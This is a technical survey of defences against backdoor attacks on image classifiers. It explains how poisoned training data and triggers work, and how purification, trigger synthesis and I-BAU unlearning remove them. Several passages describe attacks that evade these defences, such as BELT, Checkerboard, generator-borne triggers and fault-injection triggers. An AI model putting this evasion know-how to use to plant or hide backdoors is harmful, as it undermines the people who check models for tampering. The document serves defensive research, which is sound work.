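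This rounding can erase a small perturbation. Suppose for simplicity that a cell holds one number and the codebook entries are 0 and 1. A clean picture gives 0.2 and its poisoned copy gives 0.3. Both round to 0, so the decoder receives the same input and produces the same picture. A perturbation gets through only if it pushes a cell closer to a different entry. Branch and colleagues argue that an attacker can't control this precisely, but none of the attacks they tested takes the codebook into account.

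Even a codebook of 64 entries lowered attack success to almost zero, and larger codebooks mainly improved accuracy on clean images. The decoder is trained as the generator of a GAN. Without the discriminator, the defence still worked, but the decoder's images were blurry and the classifier was less accurate.

Against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, PureVQ-GAN had a clean accuracy of 94.61%, compared with 92.92% for PureGen's energy-based version, and a similar ASR of 1.64%. The comparison has several weaknesses:

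- Clean accuracy was only 92.80% in a test against Gradient Matching, an attack that makes the network misclassify one chosen picture without any trigger. PureGen scored 92.98% there. Both attacks altered 1% of the data and barely affected an undefended network's accuracy, so it is unclear why PureVQ-GAN does better in one test than in the other.
- PureVQ-GAN learned from the CIFAR-10 training set itself, poison included, while PureGen's main results come from models trained on other pictures. Familiar data probably helps clean accuracy.
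- Branch and colleagues also recommend purifying test pictures. If they did so in these tests, the low ASR doesn't show that the network is free of the backdoor.

The paper describes the method as over 50 times faster than purifiers that need hundreds of steps per image. One pass should certainly be much faster, but the paper bases this figure on the number of steps and reports no measured times.

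### Detecting, purifying and relabelling

*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) was designed to clean training sets, including those with wrong labels, though it also works on inputs. It needs a diffusion model trained on broadly similar images, but no clean dataset. It first trains a network on the poisoned data, which gives the network the backdoor, because the network's responses help to identify the poisoned images.

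A poisoned training picture might show a stop sign with a yellow square and carry the label "speed limit". DataElixir puts the picture through five rounds, each of which adds 150 steps of noise and then removes it. It keeps the last ten pictures from each round, and the backdoored network labels all 50. The network labels them "speed limit" while the square is still there and "stop" once it is gone. An ordinary picture should keep the same label throughout.

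DataElixir sorts each training picture by its 50 labels. If nearly all of them match the original label, the picture counts as clean. If nearly all agree on a different label, it counts as poisoned. If the second most common label occurs five times or more, the picture counts as suspicious. This happens either because the trigger took several rounds to disappear or because the noise damaged a clean picture.

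DataElixir then looks for the target class by measuring how varied the new labels are in each class's poisoned and suspicious groups and checking for an outlier. The labels are much more varied in the target class, where these groups consist mostly of poisoned pictures that belong to many different classes. In other classes, the groups are mostly false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, no class crossed the outlier threshold.

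Only pictures labelled as the target class need repair. DataElixir gives a poisoned picture the label that its 50 versions share. It then replaces the picture with a version that differs substantially from the original, since one that is too similar may still contain the trigger. To label suspicious pictures, it trains a second network on the data repaired so far. If that network's label for a picture matches the most common label among its 50 versions, DataElixir accepts the label and adds the picture to the training data. After further training, the second network labels the remaining suspicious pictures.

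Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in most of their tests. They then trained new networks from the purified datasets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR, no defence | Clean accuracy, purified data | ASR, purified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 attacks | 93.09% | 97.36% | 93.05% | 1.13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 attacks | 64.82% | 97.55% | 65.75% | 0.41% |

After purification, 98.1% of the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, as were 95.0% of the Tiny ImageNet labels.

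Simpler versions of the method failed. With only one round of noise and denoising per picture, DataElixir corrected the labels of 40.52% of the pictures with a BadNets trigger, and the ASR was still 98.44%. Using the most common of the 50 labels, without the second network, corrected 89.48%, but the remaining 530 or so poisoned pictures out of 5,000 were enough for an ASR of 63.63%. That correction rate would be respectable for a purifier at test time, but it is too low for cleaning training data.

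Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the network had instead learned a faint remnant of the trigger. They purified triggered test images in the same way, so that any remnant would match the one in the training data. Across five attacks, the ASR stayed between 3.12% and 4.46%.

### Triggers that survive

PureGen and PureVQ-GAN don't correct labels, so they suit clean-label attacks with small perturbations. Bhat and colleagues also tested PureGen against stronger versions of Narcissus. Poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set means poisoning every picture in the target class. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), with JPEG compression at the strongest setting tested.

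| Largest change per pixel value | Share poisoned | No defence | JPEG | PureGen, energy-based | PureGen, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 1% | 40.33% | 1.82% | 1.59% | 1.72% |
| 16 levels | 1% | 83.63% | 11.85% | 7.35% | 5.21% |
| 8 levels | 10% | 96.27% | 16.95% | 52.48% | 6.38% |
| 16 levels | 10% | 99.35% | 79.28% | 77.50% | 69.38% |

The energy-based model changes the pictures less than the diffusion model does, so it preserves them better but leaves more of a strong trigger. Alternating between the two models reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in the last row to 53.79%, which is still far too high. When the perturbation was clearly visible, at up to 64 levels, the energy-based model struggled to remove the trigger, and the diffusion model damaged the picture as well as the trigger.

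DataElixir can handle visible patches and wrong labels, but it depends on the diffusion model not having learned the trigger. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training the diffusion model on data that contained the BadNets patch. DataElixir still corrected 85.48% of the poisoned labels, but the poisoned pictures it missed were enough to produce an ASR of 99.76%. The same diffusion model worked well against four other attacks, whose triggers were not in its training data. PureGen was less sensitive to poison in its own training data, perhaps because faint perturbations are harder to learn than a fixed patch. Still, the ASR with its energy-based version rose from 8.73% to 17.73% when that version was trained on pictures with the 16-level Narcissus triggers.

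An attacker can also choose a trigger that a generative model is likely to reproduce. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies training sets that developers enlarge with generated pictures. The trigger arises inside the image generator, and the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. DataElixir lowered the ASR by only 16 to 21 points, leaving it between 51.20% and 81.50% on three datasets. The trigger probably survives because a diffusion model tends not to remove patterns that another diffusion model produced.

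Correct labels are a general problem for DataElixir because any change it makes to them can only make them worse. Against an older clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it still lowered the ASR to 1.91%, but it wrongly flagged 3.82% of clean pictures, compared with 1.20% or less for the other attacks. The outlier test also works only if most classes are untouched. Zhou and colleagues tested up to three target classes, but an all-to-all attack would leave no outlier.

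### Purify or discard?

PureGen alters every training picture, though only a few are poisoned, and the classifier is then used on unpurified pictures. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by two percentage points with the energy-based model and four with the diffusion model. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 65.20% to 63.27% with the energy-based model and much further, to 50.50%, with the diffusion model.

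Purifying fewer pictures preserves more clean accuracy. Bhat and colleagues tried ranking the pictures by energy and applying the diffusion model only to the top half. Against the 16-level attack with 1% poison, this raised clean accuracy from 86.16% to 90.52%, while the ASR rose only from 5.21% to 5.74%. DataElixir is more selective, which is probably why it loses almost no accuracy when its diffusion model suits the data. When the diffusion model was trained on faces instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 89.3% and 91.3%.

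A defender who can identify the poisoned pictures could also throw them away. Yu and colleagues object that this may lose critical training data, but recent results suggest that the loss is usually small. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses no generative model, trains a network on the poisoned data and approximates its internal representation of each picture with a mixture of clean examples from the same class. Poisoned pictures tend to differ from their approximations in the same way as one another, whereas clean pictures differ in many ways. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found 99.71% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.96% of the clean ones.

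Networks trained on the remaining pictures had an ASR of 0.54% and a clean accuracy of 94.61%, compared with 94.97% for networks trained on the original, unpoisoned data. Unlike DataElixir, SCR needs 30 trusted examples per class. It also assumes a single target class.

Purification has a clearer advantage over detection when the attacker has altered most of a class. In the Narcissus test with 10% poison, a perfect detector would discard all 5,000 pictures of the target class, leaving the network no examples of it. PureGen's diffusion version kept them all, and the resulting network had 85.86% clean accuracy and a 6.38% ASR.

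## Why model a whole distribution of triggers instead of one?

A defender who downloads a trained network has no training data to clean. But the network's output changes when the trigger is present, and trigger synthesis uses these changes to reconstruct a working trigger. The defender then retrains the network to give the true label even when the input contains this trigger.

A backdoored network usually responds to many patterns besides the attacker's trigger. Retraining against one reconstructed trigger is often enough to remove the backdoor, but it doesn't always stop the network from responding to the other patterns. Some methods therefore train a generator to produce a range of triggers.

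### Reconstructing a single trigger

The best-known method comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It describes a trigger with a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A picture x with the trigger is then

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For the yellow square on the stop sign, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. To test whether t is the target class, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

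L(f(A(x, m, Δ)), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to class t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term favours triggers that cover few pixels. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

The defender repeats the search for every class. Each class has some pattern that sends nearly all pictures to it, but in a clean network that pattern has to be large enough to outweigh the pictures' real content. In a backdoored network, the attacker's trigger already does this for the target class, so the search should find a pattern no larger than that trigger. The defender can then identify the target class by its unusually small pattern.

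Suppose a network has five classes and the search returns masks of size 12, 64, 70, 76 and 82. The median is 70. The distances from it are 58, 6, 0, 6 and 12, and their median is 6. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives 8.9. The smallest mask's distance from the median, 58, is 6.5 times this. That is above the cut-off of 2, so the defender concludes that the first class is the target.

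To repair a network, Wang and colleagues usually took 10% of the training data, pasted the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those pictures, kept the true labels and retrained the network for one pass. On German road signs, ASR fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy from 96.51% to 92.91%. After the repair, ASR was at most 6.70% in all six networks they tested. The reconstructed trigger was essential for the four with BadNets backdoors, because retraining them on clean pictures alone left ASR above 93%.

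### One backdoor, many triggers

In the four BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original white square, with some pixels missing or discoloured. In the other two networks, which recognised faces and carried TrojanNN backdoors, the search found patterns that looked nothing like the originals and were in a different part of the picture. In one case the mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger.

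This mismatch can make a repair fail. Wang and colleagues also tried switching off the neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In one of the face networks, removing 30% of the neurons in a late layer lowered the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining worked better despite the mismatch, lowering the original trigger's success rate to 3.70%.

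The families of patterns that Qiao and colleagues reconstructed were just as varied. One of their triggers was a 3 × 3 checkerboard, but the network also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. A search that returns one pattern may find either the original checkerboard or the swapped one.

Near-copies of a trigger work because attackers want triggers to survive noise and compression. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain why less similar patterns can work too. Let φ(x) be the features of a picture, the list of numbers that the network computes before its final layer. They average the features of clean pictures and of triggered ones, and take the difference:

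d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

The trigger moves most images' features roughly in direction d, and the final layer's score for the target class rises sharply along d. Any other pattern that moves the features far enough in that direction has the same effect, whatever it looks like.

Abad and colleagues found such patterns for BadNets, blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors, including some that still worked after a repair. However, their search computes a separate perturbation for each picture, and clean networks are vulnerable to such perturbations too. Abad and colleagues therefore rely on the match with d to tell a backdoor from this ordinary vulnerability.

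### Learning a distribution without samples

Ordinary generative models can't learn this family of triggers because they need real examples to train on. A GAN compares real examples with its generator's output, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by compressing and rebuilding them. No examples are available here, and even the attacker knows only one member of the family. Testing random patterns on the network is infeasible because a 3 × 3 colour patch consists of 27 numbers, which allows about 10^65 patterns at the usual 256 levels per number.

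Qiao and colleagues call their solution the max-entropy staircase approximator, or MESA. It gives each candidate trigger s a score F(s), the average probability the network assigns to the target class when s is added to an image. This score replaces the attack success rate (ASR), which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

MESA sets several levels β, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and trains a separate generator for each. Each generator turns random noise z into triggers. Ideally, the generator for level β_i produces every trigger whose score F(s) exceeds β_i, all equally often. All three generators would then produce a trigger that scores 0.95, but only the first would produce one that scores 0.6. Combining their outputs gives a stepped distribution that is highest for the most effective triggers.

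With enough levels, the staircase can approximate F as closely as the defender likes. Suppose there are N evenly spaced levels, β_i = i/N, and the i-th set has volume V_i. A generator that covers this set evenly has density 1/V_i inside it and 0 outside, so multiplying the density by V_i gives a step of height 1. At a trigger s, the steps add up to the number of levels that F(s) exceeds, and dividing by N gives F(s) to within 1/N. A repair doesn't need this precision, so Qiao and colleagues use either one generator or an equal mix of three.

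To make a generator cover its set evenly, MESA maximises its entropy, which measures how spread out its triggers are. Entropy is hard to compute directly for outputs with many dimensions. MESA instead estimates the mutual information between a trigger and the noise it came from, meaning how much one reveals about the other. If the generator turned all noise into the same trigger, that trigger would reveal nothing about the noise. The estimate uses a second network, M, which learns to give high scores to triggers paired with their own noise and low scores to mismatched pairs:

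Î = E_matched[M] − log E_mismatched[e^M]

The generator then minimises

max(0, β_i − F(G_i(z))) − α · Î

The first part is a hinge loss. At β = 0.8, a trigger with a score of 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, but triggers with scores of 0.8 and 0.95 both add nothing. Producing only the strongest trigger therefore doesn't lower this part of the loss any further, and the second part pushes the generator to spread its triggers out. The balance between the two parts depends on α. With α = 0, the triggers clustered around a few points, and with α = 10, they spread so widely that their average ASR was low. Most of the experiments use α = 0.1.

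The repair has three steps:

1. Run MESA for every class. A class counts as attacked if the generated triggers have a high ASR.
2. Train generators at several levels for each attacked class, and retrain the network on clean pictures, pasting a generated trigger on a small share of them and keeping the true labels.
3. Keep the level that gives the best repair. Measuring this requires the original trigger, so in a real attack the defender mixes the generators instead.

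The loss in the second step is the same as the one that planted the backdoor, except that the true label y replaces the target class t:

(1 − r) · L(f(x), y) + r · L(f(T(x)), y)

Here T pastes on a newly generated trigger, and r is the share of pictures that receive one, 1% in the tests.

### The test on 51 triggers

A 3 × 3 patch of black and white pixels can form 512 patterns. Qiao and colleagues treated rotations, reflections and inversions of a pattern as duplicates, which left 51. They used each of these as a backdoor trigger in a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training images and put the trigger at a random position in each one.

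MESA easily identified the target class. Its generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for every other class. The table shows how well the attacker's original trigger worked before and after retraining, as a range over the 51 patterns.

| Triggers used for retraining | ASR of the original trigger |
|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 92.3–99.8% |
| One reconstructed trigger | 2.4–51.4% |
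| MESA's generator, β = 0.9 | 1.2–5.9% |

The average ASR after MESA was 3.4%, close to the 2.4% that Qiao and colleagues achieved by retraining with the original trigger. They saw no loss of clean accuracy. Changing the level made little difference, and ASR always stayed below 9.1%. Ten triggers with random colours gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

Modeling a single trigger worked as well as MESA on the easy patterns, but its results on the hard ones varied greatly from run to run. MESA's main advantage is therefore reliability, which matters because a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't tell whether a particular run went well.

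Still, the 51.4% doesn't mean Neural Cleanse would fail that badly. The single-trigger method in this test was a simplified version without a mask, and it retrained with triggers on 1% of the pictures instead of 20%. When Wang and colleagues tried squares of random colours on four networks, their repair brought ASR below 4.2% each time. The test behind the 51.4% also compares one pattern with many, so it doesn't show whether a generator is better than retraining against ten separate reconstructions together.

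MESA had other advantages in this test that a real defender might lack. It was given the size of the trigger and how the attacker applied it. It also had 8,000 clean pictures, over three times the 2,500 that Wei and colleagues allow the defender. The triggers covered less than 1% of the picture, and MESA still had to search every class. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a generator could also learn how transparent each pixel should be, which would let it find triggers of any shape up to a maximum size, but they didn't test this.

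Sources also disagree on how closely a reconstructed trigger must match the original. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, warns that repair becomes much less effective when the reconstruction differs from the original. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) cites evidence that retraining with randomly generated images as triggers can lower the attack success rate to below 30% if the defender knows the target class. That is a large improvement for such crude substitutes, but far from a reliable repair. The same paper argues that precision matters more against newer attacks, which hide the trigger among the ordinary features of a class. An imprecise search may reconstruct those features instead of the trigger.

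### A trigger generator without clean data

Neural Cleanse and MESA both need clean pictures, and searching every class takes time. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on a network that recognised 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems. It first makes substitute images by model inversion, which adjusts an image until the network confidently assigns it to a given class. It then trains a single generator G(z, t) for all classes, with noise z and class t as inputs.

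The generator is a conditional GAN, but an unusual one. The backdoored network takes the place of the discriminator, and its weights don't change. The generator minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The first is −log of the probability that the network assigns to class t when the trigger is added to a substitute picture.
- The second is meant to keep the triggered picture indistinguishable from the original.
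- The third is a hinge loss, max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − c), which penalises triggers whose total size exceeds a limit c.

As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small trigger reveals the target class. To repair the network, the defender adds generated triggers to 15% of the substitute pictures and retrains with the labels from model inversion. In Chen and colleagues' tests on five networks, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 97.4% to between 7.4% and 9.7%. With clean data, the rate fell to about 3%.

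None of DeepInspect's three losses rewards variety, so its generator could ignore the noise and return almost the same trigger every time. MESA includes an entropy term to prevent this. DeepInspect nominally learns a distribution, but nothing in its training makes that distribution cover the attacker's trigger.

Its clearest advantage is speed on networks with many classes. It was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse with 2,622 classes, but slower with 10 or 43. Chen and colleagues also report that it detected backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but they ran both methods on the substitute pictures, and Neural Cleanse was designed for real ones. With clean data, the two detected backdoors about equally well.

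### Starting from the benign features

All three methods assume that the attacker pastes a pattern onto the picture or adds one to it. WaNet warps the picture instead, and Input-Aware triggers differ from picture to picture. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the assumption by starting with clean pictures, which the defender has. Its method, BTI-DBF, first works out which features the network uses for ordinary classification, then looks for triggers in the remaining features.

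Write the network as S_b(S_a(x)), where S_a computes the features and S_b turns them into a label. BTI-DBF gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and collects the weights in a mask m that minimises

L(S_b(S_a(x) · m), y) − L(S_b(S_a(x) · (1 − m)), y)

over the clean set. The first term is small if the selected features are enough to classify the pictures correctly. The second, because of the minus sign, favours masks whose leftover features give wrong answers. Those leftovers should include the ones that the backdoor uses.

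BTI-DBF then trains a generator G that takes a picture and returns an altered version of it. The generator minimises

‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))) · m‖ − ‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))) · (1 − m)‖

while keeping G(x) within a fixed distance of x. It therefore learns small changes that leave the benign features alone and alter the others as much as possible. The target class doesn't appear in either formula, so there is no need to search every class. The whole reconstruction took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10.

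Xu and colleagues tested whether the reconstructed triggers led to the right target class, in 50 trials per attack. One of the older methods in the comparison, *UNICORN* (2023), can reconstruct triggers in a network's features as well as in pixels. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colours in the picture.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
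| Blended | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| WaNet | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 18% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 34% | 98% |

On the last three attacks, Neural Cleanse did little or no better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. BTI-DBF depends heavily on its first step. Without it, the generator worked with all the features at once and found the right class in only 22% to 68% of trials, depending on the attack.

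BTI-DBF's generator returns a single altered version of each picture, so it doesn't model a distribution of triggers. To deal with the other triggers, BTI-DBF repeats its steps. After retraining the network to classify the altered pictures correctly, it separates the features again, updates the generator to find what the network still responds to, and retrains the network. The attack success rate of a BadNets trigger was 21.54% after one round and 1.36% after five.

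Wang and colleagues had seen a similar result when they planted nine square triggers in different positions, all with the same target class. One run of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one of them, but three runs brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. Repeated searching can therefore replace a model of the whole family of triggers, at least when each repair also weakens triggers that the search hasn't found.

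### Attacks that defeat trigger synthesis

The outlier test in Neural Cleanse is easier to defeat than the search. On road signs measuring 32 × 32 pixels, a trigger larger than 14 × 14 needed a mask as big as those of the clean classes, so it no longer stood out. The test also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still reconstructed the triggers, and retraining against all of them lowered the average ASR to 2.83% even when every class was a target. DeepInspect detected a backdoor with five target classes out of ten but missed one with seven.

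Clean classes can also have small, effective triggers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a trigger with a high success rate for every class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whether or not the class was the target. The trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Retraining against such a pattern teaches the network to ignore a real feature of the class.

BTI-DBF also has weaknesses. *BAN* (2024) points out that the mask m is unconstrained, so it can become all ones, which classifies every feature as benign and leaves no backdoor features for the generator to target. Constraining the mask fixed this in that paper's tests. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF reconstructed a BadNets trigger well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger was very different from the original and of little use for purifying inputs.

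A recent clean-label attack, *Checkerboard* (2026), defeats the method more thoroughly. It covers the whole picture with a faint pattern, and the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructed from the network didn't favour any class. The paper suggests that the pattern is hard to separate from ordinary content because the two overlap everywhere. That can't be the full explanation, because Xu and colleagues had removed a backdoor whose chessboard pattern also covered the whole picture, lowering its ASR from 100% to 0%. That attack used wrong labels, which may have made the backdoor's features easier to separate.

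Attackers can also shrink the set of triggers that work. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds pictures to the training data that carry near-copies of the trigger but keep their true labels, so that only a close match activates the backdoor. A search then has far fewer working triggers to find, and the attack evaded seven defences with almost no loss of ASR. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) concludes from such attacks that the strength of a planted trigger is a poor predictor of how hard it is to find any working one.

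The broadest record of how well trigger synthesis works comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran many rounds of backdoor detection. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger synthesis performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. It worked less well when several triggers shared a target class or when the trigger resembled ordinary data, and it often needed a lot of computation and careful tuning.

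Some backdoors have no trigger in the input. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes an attack that activates the backdoor by physically disturbing the chip while the network runs. The disturbance changes the network's internal features directly, so no search over images can reconstruct the trigger.

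## How does hypergradient unlearning remove a trigger nobody has seen?

Trigger synthesis finds and removes a trigger in separate steps. Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) alternates between the two in short rounds. Each round searches for the perturbation that does the most harm at the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. The adjustment follows a hypergradient, which also accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights.

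### One perturbation for the whole clean set

Let (x₁, y₁) to (x_n, y_n) be the pictures and labels in the clean set, and f_θ the network with weights θ. A perturbation δ is a list of numbers to add to a picture's pixel values. Zeng and colleagues define the average loss under one shared perturbation as

H(δ, θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

and look for the weights that solve

min_θ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ C) H(δ, θ)

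The main tests limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to C = 10. On a 32 × 32 colour picture with values from 0 to 1, a norm of 10 is enough to turn a 5 × 5 square from black to white, or to shift every value by 0.18.

Ordinary adversarial training, which defends against adversarial examples, has the maximum inside the sum:

min_θ (1/n) · Σ max_(‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

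Each picture now has its own worst perturbation. An invented example with two pictures and three possible perturbations shows the difference.

| Perturbation | Loss on picture 1 | Loss on picture 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adversarial training uses P on picture 1 and Q on picture 2, for an average loss of 4. I-BAU has to use the same perturbation on both pictures, so it uses R. A backdoor trigger resembles R because the attacker wants it to work on any picture. Training against P and Q would make the network more robust in general but might not remove the trigger.

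The objective has no separate term for clean accuracy and doesn't strictly need one, because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss on the clean set, so weights that make the worst-case loss small must also classify the clean set well.

The formula assumes that the attacker adds the same numbers to every picture, but few triggers fit this exactly. A pasted square changes each picture differently, depending on the pixels it covers, and warped or input-specific triggers fit the formula even less. I-BAU still removed WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors in tests by Zeng and colleagues, probably because an added pattern can activate the same features as the real trigger.

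### Why the search works against the true label

I-BAU maximises the loss on the true label, so unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't have to search each class in turn. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. This loss rises whenever probability moves from the true label to any other, including the one the attacker chose.

A trigger that makes the network classify every sign as a speed limit produces a high loss, and so does an all-to-all trigger. Only pictures already in the target class, about a tenth of a balanced clean set with ten classes, add nothing to the loss.

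Zeng and colleagues describe trigger synthesis as a special case of their minimax problem, in which the defender solves the maximisation and the minimisation separately. With this approach, another trigger may still work once the network ignores the synthesised one, so I-BAU searches for a trigger again after every weight update.

### Why simple alternation was unstable

The obvious approach is to borrow from adversarial training. The defender finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, treats it as fixed, takes a gradient step that lowers the loss under it, and repeats.

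Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, using an existing algorithm for universal perturbations. ASR varied greatly from run to run, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. With I-BAU in the same setting, ASR fell quickly and more smoothly, and a single weight update could be enough. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher.

They give two reasons for the instability. The first is that the existing algorithm computes a perturbation for each picture and adds the results together. If one picture's perturbation brightens a pixel and another's darkens it, the changes cancel, and the sum may not fool the model on either picture.

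The other reason concerns the gradient step. Treating the perturbation as fixed relies on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation:

∇_θ max_δ H(δ, θ) = ∇_θ H(δ*, θ)

Here δ* is the perturbation that maximises H. By the theorem, the defender can ignore how δ* depends on the weights, but only if the search has found the maximum, and in practice the search stops early.

Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem holds only for convex losses, but that condition is too strict, since *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the theorem for continuously differentiable functions. Many networks don't meet this condition either, because their gradients jump at certain inputs, but adversarial training still consistently lowered the worst-case loss in that paper's experiments. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes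 that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, although the resulting networks are robust in practice. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the gradient can mislead when the search ends far from the maximum. Stopping early therefore isn't always a problem, but it is when the search is poor, as it appears to have been in the universal algorithm.

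Even a perfect search leaves a problem if several perturbations are harmful. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises work by Latorre and colleagues showing that a step against one adversarial example can make a network more vulnerable to others. I-BAU doesn't avoid this problem, because it also works against one perturbation per round.

The 20-run test compares two methods that differ in both the search and the gradient, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the hypergradient. I-BAU also needed more rounds when the same experiments were run on two other models of graphics card, which suggests that small numerical differences affect it.

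### Deriving the hypergradient

Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are θ. The defender wants to lower

ψ(θ) = H(δ(θ), θ)

The weights affect this loss in two ways. They determine how the network classifies a picture with a given perturbation, and they determine which perturbation the search returns. The chain rule gives one term for each:

∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ · ∇_δ H

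The hypergradient is the sum of a direct term and an indirect term. The direct term, ∇_θ H, is the gradient that simple alternation uses. The indirect term multiplies ∇_δ H, the slope of the loss as the perturbation changes, by a matrix called the response Jacobian, ∇δ(θ). This matrix holds the rate at which each number in the perturbation changes with each weight.

Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, gives ∇_θ H and ∇_δ H. The response Jacobian is harder because δ(θ) comes from a search, not a formula. The implicit function theorem provides it if the search reaches a peak inside the size limit. At a peak the slope is zero:

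∇_δ H(δ(θ), θ) = 0

When the weights change slightly, the peak moves and the slope at the new peak is again zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ therefore gives

∇²_δδ H · ∇δ(θ) + ∇²_δθ H = 0

and solving for the response Jacobian gives

∇δ(θ) = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ · ∇²_δθ H

The Hessian, ∇²_δδ H, describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The mixed matrix ∇²_δθ H describes how the slope of the loss with respect to the perturbation changes with the weights. The formula requires an invertible Hessian, so it does not apply on a flat ridge, where many neighbouring perturbations give the same high loss.

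This derivation assumes that δ is at a maximum of H. There, ∇_δ H is zero, so the indirect term is also zero and only the direct term of Danskin's theorem remains. I-BAU applies the formula to perturbations that fall short of the maximum, where the formula is approximate. Zeng and colleagues justify this by analogy with optimisation methods that tolerate an inaccurate Hessian.

Newton's method, which estimates the location of a peak from the slope and curvature at a nearby point, offers a more direct justification. Its estimate of the remaining step to the peak is

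v = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ · ∇_δ H

Moving the perturbation by v changes the direct gradient by about ∇²_θδ H · v, which is the indirect term. The hypergradient therefore estimates what the direct gradient would be if the search were completed.

### A worked example

Take a network with one weight θ, a perturbation that is a single number d, and the loss

H(d, θ) = θd − d²/2 + (θ − 2)²/2

At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is d = 1, because the slope θ − d is zero there. Suppose the search starts at 0 and stops at d = 0.5.

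| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient | d + θ − 2 | −0.5 |
| Remaining slope | θ − d | 0.5 |
| Response of d to θ | −(−1)⁻¹ · 1 | 1 |
| Indirect term | 1 × 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hypergradient | −0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |

We can check this by substituting the true worst perturbation, d = θ, into the loss. The worst-case loss is then θ²/2 + (θ − 2)²/2, and its slope, 2θ − 2, is 0 at θ = 1. The weight is already optimal, so the hypergradient is correct to be zero there. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

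A defender who used only the direct gradient would raise θ. If every search stopped halfway, at d = θ/2, the updates would settle at θ = 4/3. The worst-case loss there is 1.11, compared with 1.00 at θ = 1.

The indirect term is useful only because the search stops before it reaches d = 1. If the search had finished there, the direct gradient and the remaining slope would both have been 0, and the indirect term would have added nothing.

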